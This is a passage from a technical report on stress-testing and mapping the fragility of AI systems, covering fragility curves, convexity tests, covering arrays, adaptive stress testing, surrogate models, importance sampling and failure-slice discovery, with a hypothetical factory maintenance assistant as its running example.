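The threshold a is the stress at which half of the components fail, and b is the steepness. A high b means an abrupt change, whereas a high β in the lognormal formula means a gradual one. The logistic curve extends easily to several stressors, such as wind and rain, because each one adds its own b(x − a) term inside the exponential.

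The choice between the two shapes can greatly change the estimated failure rate. A logistic curve with a = 0.20 and b = 24 agrees with the assistant's lognormal curve when 10% or 20% of characters are wrong. At 5%, however, it gives a failure probability of 2.7% instead of 0.3%, which would raise the first factory's overall failure rate to about 4.1%, roughly double the earlier estimate. Tests at 10% and 20% could not show which curve was right. Developers therefore need many tests at mild levels, where most use takes place, even though few of those tests will fail.

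Records of real use can make a system look more fragile than it is. Dunn and colleagues simulated failures of grid components with known thresholds, using ten years of hourly wind speeds from a site in Northern California, to test whether maximum likelihood and a Bayesian method could recover the thresholds. Both methods estimated the average threshold to within 5% when it was 65 or 70 metres per second, and to within 10% when it was 75. But the estimates were systematically too low, because strong components seldom faced a wind that could break them and so weak ones dominated the data.

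Low estimates are cautious but expensive, and both methods tended to recommend more upgrades than the grid needed. The Bayesian method did somewhat better because it allowed for differences between components. A developer who fits a curve to the assistant's logs could get the same bias, since the logs will contain few badly garbled questions. Deliberately testing at high severity levels reduces this bias.

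### The convexity test

A fragility curve gives the probability of failure at a known level of stress. Taleb and Douady instead ask how much serious harm increases when conditions become more variable. Their definition starts with a normal value, Ω, and a breaking level, K, on the harmful side of it. With lower values of x being worse and p(x) as the probability density, the harm beyond the breaking level is

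ξ = ∫ (Ω − x) p(x) dx, for all x below K

The paper defines fragility as the rate at which ξ, the harm beyond K, rises as variability rises. It measures variability as the same integral taken over all x below Ω. Suppose x follows a bell curve and K lies two standard deviations below the mean. If the curve becomes 10% wider and K stays fixed, total shortfall below the mean rises by 10%, but the harm beyond K rises by about 56%. So an error in estimating ordinary variation can cause a much larger error in estimating disasters. The definition includes the size of each shortfall as well as its probability, because two systems may fall below K equally often and do very different amounts of damage.

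Measuring this directly is difficult because events beyond K are rare. Taleb and Douady therefore prove a link between fragility and curvature. Suppose that an outcome depends on some source of stress, and that it gets worse at an increasing rate as the stress grows. Far enough into the harmful range, and provided the relationship is roughly straight elsewhere, the outcome is more fragile than the source of stress itself. Testers can look for this acceleration without knowing the probability of extreme events. If f(x) is the harm at stress x, the test is

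[f(x + Δ) + f(x − Δ)] / 2 − f(x)

A positive result means a step towards worse conditions adds more harm than an equal step towards better conditions removes. Taleb and Douady give the example of a government that expects unemployment to average 9% and forecasts a deficit of 200 billion. At 8% the deficit would be 75 billion, and at 10% it would be 550 billion. If the two rates are equally likely, the expected deficit is 312.5 billion, so the forecast is 112.5 billion too low even though the estimate of average unemployment was right.

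The same formula appears in Taleb and West (2023), *Working With Convex Responses*, which compares two equal doses of a cancer drug with a high dose followed by a low one. For small steps, the result is approximately half of Δ² times the second derivative of f. Doubling the step then roughly quadruples the result, so testers should compare two systems only at the same step size.

Some measurement errors cancel out in this test. Taleb and Douady compare it to an inaccurate ruler, which cannot give a child's correct height but can show that the child is growing. If a faulty scoring program adds five percentage points to the assistant's failure rate at every level, the test's result does not change.

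The test also gives different results for the two invented assistants from the start of the report. Averaging the values for one and five superseded procedures, then subtracting the value for three, gives (8 + 12)/2 − 10 = 0 percentage points for the first assistant and (4 + 70)/2 − 26 = 11 percentage points for the second.

These levels were equally spaced, as the formula requires. The levels for typing errors were unequally spaced, at 2%, 5% and 10% of characters. The first assistant's failure rates in that row were 6%, 8% and 10%, so they rose by two percentage points per level but more slowly relative to the share of wrong characters. Someone who applied the formula to the level numbers would miss this slowdown.

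### When failure is already common

The test can mislead when a system already fails most of the time. Suppose an assistant has these error rates at six equally spaced levels:

| Level | Error rate | Result of the test, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | n/a |
| 2 | 4% | +2 |
| 3 | 10% | +9.5 |
| 4 | 35% | +5 |
| 5 | 70% | −10 |
| 6 | 85% | n/a |

At level 3, the calculation is (4 + 35)/2 − 10 = +9.5, a useful warning that errors are about to rise sharply. At level 5, it is (35 + 85)/2 − 70 = −10. The result is negative because an even mixture of levels 4 and 6 would produce 60% errors instead of 70%. The assistant benefits from variable conditions in this narrow sense, but its error rates at levels 4, 5 and 6 are all too high for anyone to be using it there.

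The sign changes because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, so a steeply rising curve must eventually flatten. An assistant that is always wrong gets a result of zero, the same as one that is always right. Testers should therefore read the result alongside the error rate and focus on the first level where the result becomes clearly positive. They also need enough data to identify that level. With 100 separate questions at each level, the standard error at level 3 is about 4 percentage points, and the +2 at level 2 could easily be chance.

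Taleb and Douady classify S-shaped responses as robust because the harm has an upper limit. But a limit on the number of errors may not limit the harm. If the assistant's mistakes at level 4 are mostly wrong part numbers and those at level 6 are mostly unsafe instructions, harm may continue to accelerate after the error rate has levelled off. Developers who have recorded the severity of each failure should use severity-weighted harm for f.

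### Bank stress tests

In an early application of the test, *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Taleb, Canetti and colleagues, 2012) used it on stress tests of 12 large US banks. The paper is an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper and does not represent the IMF's official views. The main scenario was almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016, which had an estimated probability of about 4%, based on past data. For each bank, a model estimated the Tier 1 capital ratio, which is the bank's core capital as a share of its risk-weighted assets.

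Bank 1 ended the scenario with a capital ratio of 1.639%. With 1.5 percentage points more growth over the whole period, its ratio would have been 2.835%, and with 1.5 points less it would have been 0.373%. The average of these two is 1.604%, which is 0.035 points below the original. Because more capital is better, a negative difference means fragility, but Bank 1's is tiny.

Bank 3 was much more fragile. Its capital ratio fell by another 7.6 points when credit growth, loan losses and income all moved by a typical amount in the harmful direction, but rose by only 3.4 points when they moved by the same amount in the helpful direction. Under the ordinary stress test, Bank 3 had the seventh-largest capital loss among the 12 banks. The convexity test ranked it most fragile on one comparison and second on another, but a supervisor who had seen only the stress test ranking would probably have worried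 about other banks.

Supervisors still need the first ranking to identify banks like Bank 6. It lost 15 points of capital, the second-largest loss, but ranked only eighth and tenth for fragility because further shocks changed its ratio comparatively little. This result suggests that the fragility test would be a poor substitute for ordinary stress tests. Taleb and colleagues recommend it as an addition to them.

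They also applied it to the public debt of seven countries and found that a fall in growth always raised debt by more than an equal rise in growth reduced it. In the most extreme case, a large fall in growth raised the ratio of debt to national income by 80 percentage points, while an equal rise lowered it by 63.

Taleb and colleagues say the test is reliable only if losses have a distribution with a single peak, the model errs in the same direction throughout, and the higher-order differences do not have opposite signs. An S-shaped error curve can violate the last condition. Taleb and Douady add that the test cannot detect a variable missing from the model. For example, if a bank's model omits the possibility of a depositor panic, the result will not include the curvature a panic would cause.

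Taleb and Douady also state that their test outperforms stress tests and other common risk measures, but they do not compare them directly on data. The IMF paper could not check its rankings against what happened to the banks, because it appeared in 2012 and its scenarios ran until 2016. The test's arithmetic is sound, but these papers do not establish how well it predicts actual failures.

### The margin to reversal

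When somebody will act on an output, one measure of its fragility is the margin to reversal, which is how far an estimate can move before the decision changes. Suppose a machine breakdown costs a factory 50,000 and replacing the part beforehand costs 4,000. The factory should replace the part if p × 50,000 exceeds 4,000, where p is the probability of a breakdown, so the decision changes at p = 0.08. If the assistant estimates that p = 0.12, the margin is 0.04, or a third of the estimate.

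Whether this is enough depends on how much the estimate moves under realistic stressors. If rewording the work order shifts it by 0.01, the decision stays the same. If removing a vibration reading can lower it by 0.05, the factory shouldn't rely on the estimate when that reading is missing. An estimate that varies between 0.30 and 0.60 is much less stable, but the factory should replace the part anywhere in that range.

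When several numbers are uncertain, the margin for any one of them can overstate how much error the conclusion can tolerate. With p at 0.12, the cost of a breakdown would have to fall by a third, to about 33,000, before replacement stopped being worthwhile. But if p is 0.10 and a breakdown costs 40,000, the expected loss falls to 4,000 and the margin is gone, even though neither estimate was off by more than 20%.

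Developers should also consider how much a wrong decision would cost, because not every reversal is a serious failure. If the true probability of a breakdown is 0.07, replacing the part wastes only 500 on average, because the expected loss from a breakdown is 3,500. If the true probability is 0.30 and a missing reading makes the assistant report 0.05, leaving the part in place costs an extra 11,000 on average, which is a serious failure.

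### Dropping a few data points

A conclusion can also depend on a handful of observations. Suppose an assistant saved technicians an average of one minute per question over 1,000 questions, but saved 2,000 minutes on one of them. Without that question, technicians would have lost an average of about one minute per question by using the assistant. The original average was correct, but a factory manager would want to know that the case for buying the assistant depended on a single question.

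Finding the important observations is much harder in a large dataset with a complicated analysis. With only 1,000 observations, there are more than eight trillion ways to drop five. Broderick, Giordano and Meager developed a faster method in 2020. It gives every observation a weight of 1 and uses calculus to estimate how the conclusion would change if that weight fell slightly. The analyst adds up these estimates to find the small group whose removal should change the conclusion most.

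*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to the Elo system used in chess, and ranks the language models by score. If two models have scores A and B, the probability that the first wins is 1 / (1 + exp(−(A − B))).

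Huang and colleagues tested the top position by comparing the leading model with its rivals, starting with the closest. For each pair, they searched for a small set of votes whose removal should reverse the two models' order, including votes about other models, since these also affect the scores. They then removed those votes and recalculated all the scores exactly, so every reversal they report is real, although the approximate search may have missed others. The test took less than three minutes on a laptop for a dataset of about 50,000 votes.

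Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, was enough to change the top model on Chatbot Arena. The ranking from MT-bench, a set of carefully written questions with expert judges, was considerably more robust. Huang and colleagues think the expert judges and better questions are the likely reason, but they did not test the two separately. Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more or less sensitive than rankings based on language models' judgements.

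Huang and colleagues looked for the most influential votes, and two votes chosen at random would almost certainly not have changed the winner. A small change in the scores was enough, because rankings are most sensitive when scores are close together. The two leading models could reasonably be considered effectively tied, and a company that chose the first over the second solely because of its rank would be relying on a negligible difference.

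Developers can run the same check on a fragility map by removing questions and seeing whether the comparison changes. The two invented assistants both have a failure rate of exactly 10%, so removing one failed question from either assistant's results would make that assistant look better. The gap between 12% and 70% at the worst level of superseded procedures would remain even if developers removed many questions.

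### Disturbing a network's parameters

All of these measures treat the AI system as fixed and vary its conditions or the data about it. Some earlier work on neural networks varied the system itself. In *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023) studied four networks that classify images. They set some of a network's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) to zero and measured how much accuracy it lost.

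They removed parameters in 25 steps, in three ways. The first started with the lowest values and worked up, the second started with the highest and worked down, and the third removed only a narrow band of values at a time. They repeated the tests on images that an adversarial attack had altered slightly to make the networks misclassify them.

Pravin and colleagues judged whether a loss of accuracy was large by comparing it with a baseline that falls in proportion to the share of parameters removed. If 40% of a layer's parameters are gone, the baseline is 60% of the original accuracy. They subtracted the baseline from the measured accuracy at each step and added up the differences. A clearly negative total meant that the parameters were fragile, a total near zero that they were robust, and a clearly positive total that they were "antifragile".

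This last label is easy to misread because a step can count towards antifragility even when the network gets considerably worse. For example, a network that falls from 90% to 70% accuracy after losing 40% of a layer's parameters is still above the baseline of 54%. A high score from Pravin and colleagues often means only that the layer had more parameters than it needed, whereas Taleb and Douady call something antifragile only if it gains from variability and is also protected against large losses.

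The first convolutional layer, which processes the raw image, and the final linear layer were fragile in all four networks. In one network, Pravin and colleagues could remove all the parameters of certain layers between these with only a slight loss of accuracy. They attribute this to the normalisation step after each layer, which still passed on information from training.

They also used the scores to choose which layers to retrain. When they retrained only the layers that were not fragile, the networks classified more of the attacked images correctly than after ordinary training. The networks were small by current standards and the experiments used one simple kind of attack, so the results may not carry over to large language models.

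The distinction between disturbing a system and disturbing its conditions still matters for a fragility map. A company that compresses a model to run it on cheaper hardware changes the model's parameters. If the model has little spare capacity, even a small change of this kind could shift its fragility curves.

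## How can a search find failures nobody listed?

Ten stressors with five levels each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. If the maintenance assistant took ten seconds to answer, asking it one question per combination would take about three years. Testers can therefore run only a tiny share of the combinations, and which failures they find depends on how they choose them.

A search works only with the stressors, levels and events that people give it, but it can discover a combination, an order of events or an in-between setting that nobody thought to try. For instance, the missing "withdrawn" stamp does no harm until an old procedure also reaches the model.

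Testers also have to decide what they want from the search. To show that the assistant isn't ready for release, they need only one serious failure. A developer with time for a single repair wants the most probable failure. A factory manager wants the total probability of failure, which can be much higher than the probability of the most probable one. Suppose one chain of events leads to a dangerous instruction once in 1,000 questions, and 500 other chains each do so once in 100,000. The total is 0.6%, so fixing the most probable failure removes only a sixth of the danger.

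### Covering arrays

A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of a few settings at least once. It is a good way to find some failure when testers have no idea where to look. Four stressors that can each be absent, mild or severe have 81 combinations, but nine tests include every pair of settings:

| Test | Typing errors | Irrelevant text | Missing readings | Superseded procedures |
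|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | none |
| 2 | none | mild | mild | mild |
| 3 | none | severe | severe | severe |
| 4 | mild | none | mild | severe |
| 5 | mild | mild | severe | none |
| 6 | mild | severe | none | mild |
| 7 | severe | none | severe | mild |
| 8 | severe | mild | none | severe |
| 9 | severe | severe | mild | none |

There are 54 pairs of settings, and each test covers six, so nine tests are just enough to cover them all. *Genetic Algorithms for Redundancy in Interaction Testing* (2020) uses an array of this size as an example and notes that if all nine tests pass, any remaining fault must involve at least three factors.

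That conclusion assumes that a bad combination causes a failure every time, but with language models it often doesn't. If a bad pair makes the assistant fail on 30% of questions, a tester who asks one question will miss the problem 70% of the time, while one who asks ten different questions will miss it about 3% of the time. Testers of AI systems should therefore ask many questions in each row, or use a larger array in which every pair appears several times.

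With ten stressors at five levels each, covering every pair takes at least 25 tests, because any two stressors have 25 pairs of levels and each test covers only one. Covering every triple takes at least 125. Arrays are usually somewhat larger than these lower bounds. Colbourn, a mathematician, gives an array of 13 tests that covers every triple for ten on-off factors, where the lower bound is eight.

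The US standards agency NIST says that the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ log n, where v is the number of levels, t is the number of factors in each combination and n is the total number of factors. Adding stressors as factors therefore adds few tests, while adding levels or covering larger combinations adds many.

How large the combinations need to be depends on how many conditions it takes to cause a failure. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, collected evidence on this from ordinary software:

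- In 109 recalls of medical devices, tests of every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws. The most complicated flaw needed four conditions.
- In early versions of the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.
- In the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 mission, tests of every pair found over 80% of two kinds of bug, but only about half of the bugs in the planning engine and the interfaces.

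They also analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and found that no failure in any of the software needed more than six conditions to occur. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* argues from such results that testing all combinations of four to six factors can be "effectively exhaustive", although such testing does not guarantee finding every defect.

Only 109 of the 342 recall records contained enough information to count the conditions. More importantly, a fault in ordinary software is usually a specific mistake in the code, whereas a language model might get gradually worse as mild stressors accumulate, and there is no obvious reason why this should stop at six of them. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that covering arrays may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, as AI agents do. But testers of AI components have few alternatives.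 Programmers usually judge a set of tests by how much of the code it runs, and NIST notes that such measures don't apply to many of these components.

A covering array also doesn't show which combination caused a failure. If test 8 fails, the cause could be any of its six pairs, or a single stressor. *Faster Location in Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2023) describes locating arrays, which include enough tests that different combinations produce different patterns of failures. A simpler method is to repeat test 8 with one stressor removed at a time. If removing either the typing errors or the superseded procedures stops the failure, but removing the irrelevant text doesn't, the combination of typing errors and superseded procedures probably caused it.

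### Adaptive stress testing

Covering arrays give every combination equal weight. But testers can almost always make a system fail by making conditions bad enough. For example, a self-driving car cannot avoid an oncoming car that swerves into its lane at the last moment, and finding this failure helps its designers little. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore search for the most probable path to a failure.

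They treat the search as a game that a learning program plays in a simulator. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's movement, and the simulator works out how the system responds. The program receives a reward:

- at each step before the end, log p(x | s), where p(x | s) is the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the probability density) of disturbance x in situation s
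- at the end, a fixed bonus if the system has failed
- at the end, −d if it has not, where d is how far it was from failing.

The logarithms steer the program toward likely failures. A path's probability is the product of its steps' probabilities, so adding the logarithms of the steps' probabilities gives the logarithm of the path's probability. Suppose the assistant fails after three tool delays, each with a probability of 10%. That path has a probability of 0.1% and a total log reward of −6.9. Suppose it also fails after one sensor dropout with a probability of 1% and two ordinary events with a probability of 90% each. This second path has a probability of 0.81% and a total of −4.8, so it scores higher. The bonus has to be large enough that any failure scores higher than any near miss.

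The program uses the distance d to judge whether it is getting closer to a failure. For aircraft, d is the distance between them at their closest point. The choice is less obvious for the assistant, but developers might use the probability that the model assigns to the safe instruction. Lee and colleagues say that the search can run without a distance, but a good one can speed it up greatly.

The program chooses disturbances using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far. The search returns most often to branches that have led to high rewards, with a bonus for branches it has seldom tried. The program doesn't need access to the system's internals. It picks the seeds that control the simulator's random numbers and returns to an earlier situation by replaying the same seeds from the start. This works only if the system behaves identically on each replay, which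 may not be true of a language model accessed over the internet.

### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb, descend or hold their course. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. Lee and colleagues defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

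Lee and colleagues drew starting positions for 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of radar data. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction, and simulated 2,000 flights from each starting position. It found near-collisions in 18 of the 100 encounters, while plain random simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft and 1,000 flights per encounter, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

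These figures are not accident rates, because the search started from positions likely to lead to a near-collision and steered the aircraft towards one. The search is more useful for showing how the failures happened. In several encounters, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds a pilot took to respond to the first instruction, so an instruction to climb then sent the lower aircraft towards the other one. Most of the near-collisions had several causes, such as the aircraft crossing in altitude at a bad moment while turning towards each other.

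One failure with three aircraft came from how the systems coordinate. They exchange messages in pairs to determine which aircraft will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go above and below it. In some encounters, however, all three received conflicting messages. The systems told them all to keep the same vertical speed, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew about this problem, but the search found it without anyone having specified it.

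Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side to look for cases where one system failed and the other did not. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions. In 28 of these 27,000 paths, ACAS X had a near-collision and TCAS did not. When they searched for the reverse, they found 39. Part of the explanation is that ACAS X tends to intervene later, which avoids unnecessary alarms but sometimes leaves too little time. An AI developer could use the same method to look for questions that a new version of a model gets wrong and the old version gets right, even if the new one is better overall.

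The results depend on how accurate the simulator is. This one left out the early warnings that make pilots aware of nearby traffic, so some of the failures are even less likely in reality than in the simulation. It also assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, which could hide other failures. A simulated factory for the assistant would have similar gaps, so developers should try to reproduce any important failure on the real system.

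A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The search found no near-collision in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters, either because none was possible or because it missed one. It can also keep finding one kind of failure and miss a different kind elsewhere. Starting from many positions and keeping several paths from each, as Lee and colleagues did when comparing the two systems, makes this less likely but cannot rule it out.

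### Surrogate models

When each test takes a lot of time or money, testers can fit a surrogate, a statistical model that quickly predicts the results of tests they have not run. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar results. For every untested condition, it gives a prediction and a standard error, which is small near past tests and grows with distance from them.

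Suppose the assistant's developers consider a failure rate above 20% unacceptable. For three untested conditions, the surrogate might give:

| Condition | Predicted failure rate | Standard error (points) | Probability that the true rate is above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 6 | 0.6% |
| B | 22% | 10 | 58% |
| C | 30% | 3 | over 99.9% |

The developers should test B next, because they already have a good idea of what will happen at A and C. They then add the result to the data, refit the surrogate and repeat. The tests concentrate along the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable conditions, where they are most informative.

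*Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes* (Iooss and Le Gratiet, 2017) shows how to turn such predictions into a fragility curve. Its example is an electromagnetic inspection of steam generator tubes in nuclear plants, where the curve gives the probability of detecting a flaw of a given size. Iooss and Le Gratiet fitted a Gaussian process to 100 runs of a slow simulation, then used it in place of the simulation for the thousands of evaluations the curve required. Their error bounds include the error from calculating the curve with a limited number of random draws. They also include the Gaussian process's own uncertainty, because the curve would otherwise look more certain than 100 runs can justify.

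*TestifAI* uses a different surrogate, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. If stressors act independently, their accuracies multiply, so three stressors that separately reduce a perfect model's accuracy to 90%, 80% and 70% should together reduce it to about 50%. Tests with two stressors reveal any departures from this rule, and the random forest learns from them. On four image tasks and one language task, it predicted the results for three and four stressors with an overall error below 7% and needed 60–80% fewer model runs. It was also more accurate than a forest trained on the same number of randomly chosen tests.

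*TestifAI*'s prediction errors were larger where several strong stressors compounded each other. Where all three stressors were strong, the error on one task reached 11 percentage points. The tested models were small classifiers, and a large language model may be less predictable. *TestifAI* recommends reserving some tests for combinations of three stressors if developers suspect that such interactions matter, and these tests did improve its predictions. It also checks whether the combined changes have made the input meaningless, because failing to recognise an image that people can't recognise either shouldn't count as a fault in the model.

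All surrogates are less reliable when there are many stressors or when failures are isolated. Covering ten stressors as densely as ten tests cover one would take ten billion tests. If a small region of failure lies among conditions that all seem safe, a smooth surrogate will predict success there, and the search may never test it. Developers can use a covering array to spread the first tests widely, and keep choosing some later tests at random.

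### Choosing each test from the last

Earthquake engineers have studied this kind of sequential testing for fragility curves. A few tests can produce an absurdly steep curve if the passes and failures don't overlap, as happened with the three results in the typing-error example. Tests that all pass or all fail are just as unhelpful.

Van Biesbroeck, Gauchy and colleagues (2025), in *Robust a posteriori estimation of probit-lognormal seismic fragility curves via sequential design*, choose each test to avoid such results. Their procedure has five steps:

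1. Run two tests to begin with.
2. Work out which lognormal curves are plausible, given the results so far and a mild initial assumption that discourages absurd curves.
3. For each possible earthquake strength, calculate how much a failure would change this set of curves and how much a pass would, then average the two changes according to their probabilities.
4. Run the test with the largest expected change.
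5. Repeat until new tests make little difference.

The test case was a simulated pipe system from a French nuclear reactor. Simulating 80,000 earthquakes produced a reliable reference curve. Failure meant a bend of more than 3.8 degrees at one elbow. This happened in 10% of the simulations, so an engineer who picked earthquakes at random would see mostly passes.

They repeated the experiment 100 times with up to 250 tests. With fewer than 50 tests, their method was clearly more accurate than random selection. In one example with 80 tests, its range of plausible curves followed the reference curve closely. When they measured earthquakes by spectral acceleration, the error in the central estimate stopped improving after about 100 tests, because the true curve is not exactly lognormal. Random selection still had a much larger error in the central estimate after 250 tests.

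The advantage was less clear with peak ground acceleration, which predicts the pipe's response less well. After about 100 tests, the sequential method no longer clearly outperformed random selection on this error. Van Biesbroeck and colleagues think this is because the method concentrates its tests in two areas, one on each side of the median failing intensity, and the lognormal curve fitted badly in one of them. They recommend the method for fewer than 100 tests, and suggest stopping when a new test changes the estimated curve by less than 5% and the passes and failures overlap.

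The assistant's median is 20% wrong characters, so this method would run few tests at 5%, where most real questions are. The lognormal and logistic curves differed by a factor of nine there. Developers who want the failure rate in ordinary use should reserve some tests for mild conditions, even if the method rates them as uninformative.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the total probability of failure when failures are rare. Testers run the rare, dangerous conditions more often than they occur in real use, then give each result a weight to correct for this:

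weight = (how often the condition occurs in use) / (how often it occurs in the tests)

Suppose one question in 200 retrieves mostly superseded procedures, and the assistant gives a dangerous instruction in 20% of these cases and never otherwise. The overall rate of dangerous instructions is then 0.1%. In 1,000 ordinary questions, the developers should expect one, but they have a 37% chance of seeing none.

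Instead, they ask 500 questions with superseded procedures and 500 without. They should get about 100 dangerous instructions, all from the first group. Each has a weight of 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, so the estimate is 100 × 0.01 / 1,000 = 0.1%, which is correct. The standard error is about 0.01 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary test. Ordinary testing would need more than 100,000 questions to be as precise.

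The method can go badly wrong if failures also happen where the developers did not expect them. Each ordinary question here has a weight of 0.995/0.5 = 1.99, so one dangerous instruction in the answers to those 500 questions would add 0.2 percentage points and triple the estimate. If the developers had used only 10 ordinary questions out of 1,000, each would have a weight of 99.5, and one failure would add about 10 points. More often, the ten questions would reveal no failure, and the developers would confidently report a rate that was too low.

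With many stressors, the weights become extreme. Suppose there are ten independent stressors, each present in one question in 200, and developers include each one in half of their tests. Then about 95% of real questions have no stressor, but only one test in 1,024 has none, so that test gets a weight of about 974. To prevent this, developers can overtest only a few combinations of stressors and draw a fixed share of the tests from ordinary use, which limits the size of every weight.

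Developers also need to know which combinations are dangerous. In the cross-entropy method, they run a batch of tests, keep those that came closest to failure, make similar conditions more common in the next batch, and repeat. Lee and colleagues point out that such methods find rare failures faster than plain random simulation but don't use the order of events. Developers could first use adaptive stress testing to find dangerous sequences, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the assistant fails.

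The estimate also depends on the assumed frequencies. More tests will not correct an error in these, so the developers need to check the factory's logs.

### Adding conditions with language models

Language models can suggest stressors and events that the developers left out, and did so for Nair and colleagues' radiotherapy planning system. An expert who spent five minutes on each of the 190 suggestions in that study would need about 16 hours to sort the good ones from the bad.

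Testing all 79 relevant new suggestions from that study may take fewer tests than it seems. By NIST's formula, adding them to a list of 10 stressors would only about double the size of a covering array. But if "absent" is one of five levels, each test would apply about 70 stressors at once. The assistant would probably fail nearly every test, and we would learn little from the failures. Adding a few suggestions at a time and leaving most stressors absent in each test would be more useful.

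Models can also write sequences of events, as Mascia and colleagues had them do for aviation incidents. These scenarios don't show how likely an event is, but adaptive stress testing could start from them and look for the most probable way each one ends in failure. It would still need realistic probabilities for the events and a simulator that includes them.

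## How are single failures grouped into regions?

A search might find 300 wrong answers from the maintenance assistant. Correcting them one at a time would do little to prevent wrong answers to new questions, so the developers need to group the failures into slices, such as "questions about pumps whose procedure changed this year". A slice's description is useful only if someone can use it to pick out new questions and the assistant often fails on those too.

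### Slice discovery

If the properties of each case are recorded in a table, a program can search it for groups of cases, called slices, with many errors. Slice Finder, the system in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), does this either with a decision tree or by searching a lattice that links each slice to narrower ones. For the assistant, the columns might be machine type, question length and the age of the retrieved procedure. The search will miss a slice if the property that defines it has no column.

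This often happens with images. Some models that were supposed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to look for a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. They often made mistakes on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal, and hospital records may not say which X-rays show one. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced an early method for finding such hidden slices:

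1. Embed. A neural network turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar vectors. The network has learned from pairs of images and texts, so it also places an image near words that describe it.
2. Slice. Domino forms clusters of images that have similar vectors and on which the model makes the same kind of error.
3. Describe. Domino averages the vectors in a cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. It then chooses the phrase, from a list of thousands, whose vector best matches what remains. Without the subtraction, the description of a cluster of dogs might just be "dog".

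In the second step, Domino scores how well an image fits cluster j as

P(j) × P(z | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ

Here, z is the image's vector, y is the correct label and ŷ is the model's prediction. If γ is zero, Domino groups images by content alone, and a cluster of X-rays without drains may mix right and wrong diagnoses. If γ is very large, Domino groups all the missed collapsed lungs together, even if the images have nothing else in common. The developer has to choose a value in between.

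The same approach has to change for language models, because vectors made from questions alone mostly reflect the topic. A wrong unit conversion and an outdated procedure would end up in the same cluster if both concerned pumps. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to describe what was wrong with each answer, and makes the vector from both the question and this description. To name a cluster, a language model is shown a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The correct answers keep the name from becoming too broad, since a cluster shouldn't be called "questions about pumps" if the assistant handles older pump procedures well.

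*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models pass and fail them, regardless of the tasks' content. Two tasks that the same models fail may require the same ability, even if their wording has nothing in common. This method predicted failure fairly well in a test with 2,664 tasks and 18 models. Given one failed task and one passed task, it rated the failed one as riskier 88% of the time. But it needs results from many models, which the assistant's developers may not have.

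Saban also grouped 630 records of attacks on AI agents and found that the share a language model judged successful differed by 73 to 100 percentage points from the share that worked when executed. A dense cluster of failures may therefore reflect scoring errors, so developers should check a few of the failures by hand before blaming the system.

### Scenario discovery

Policy analysts have a similar problem when they don't know which future to plan for. In *A new decision sciences for complex systems*, Lempert (2002) proposed comparing policies across large sets of simulated futures. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), Bryant and Lempert developed a way to summarise the results, which they called scenario discovery. It is now part of robust decision-making, an approach that looks for policies that work acceptably in many futures. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived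 scenarios for effective decision support*, define a scenario as a set of future states of the world in which a proposed policy fails to meet its goals.

Suppose the factory manager wants technicians to follow the assistant's instructions without a supervisor. Analysts simulate 1,000 versions of the coming year, varying how many procedures change each month, how long the document office takes to withdraw the old ones, how many technicians are new and how often sensors drop out. The policy fails if a technician carries out a dangerous instruction, which happens in 200 of the simulated years.

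The analysts then look for a box, meaning a range for each of a few conditions, that contains most of the failures and not much else. They find that 180 of the runs have more than 12 changed procedures a month and a delay of more than nine days in withdrawing the old ones. The policy fails in 150 of these. Two numbers describe the box:

- Coverage is the share of all failures that are in the box: 150/200 = 75%.
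- Density is the share of runs in the box that fail: 150/180 = 83%.

Outside the box, the policy fails in 50 of 820 runs, or 6%. Analysts usually have to accept lower coverage to get higher density. A box around all 1,000 runs has 100% coverage but 20% density, while a box around a single failed run has 100% density but 0.5% coverage.

The usual algorithm for finding boxes is the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher invented. *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014) sets out its steps, which for the factory would be:

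1. Start with a box around all the runs.
2. For each condition, consider cutting off the 5% of runs with the lowest values or the 5% with the highest. Four conditions give eight possible cuts.
3. Make the cut that leaves the highest failure rate inside the box.
4. Repeat until the box reaches a minimum size.
5. Move an edge back out if this raises the failure rate.

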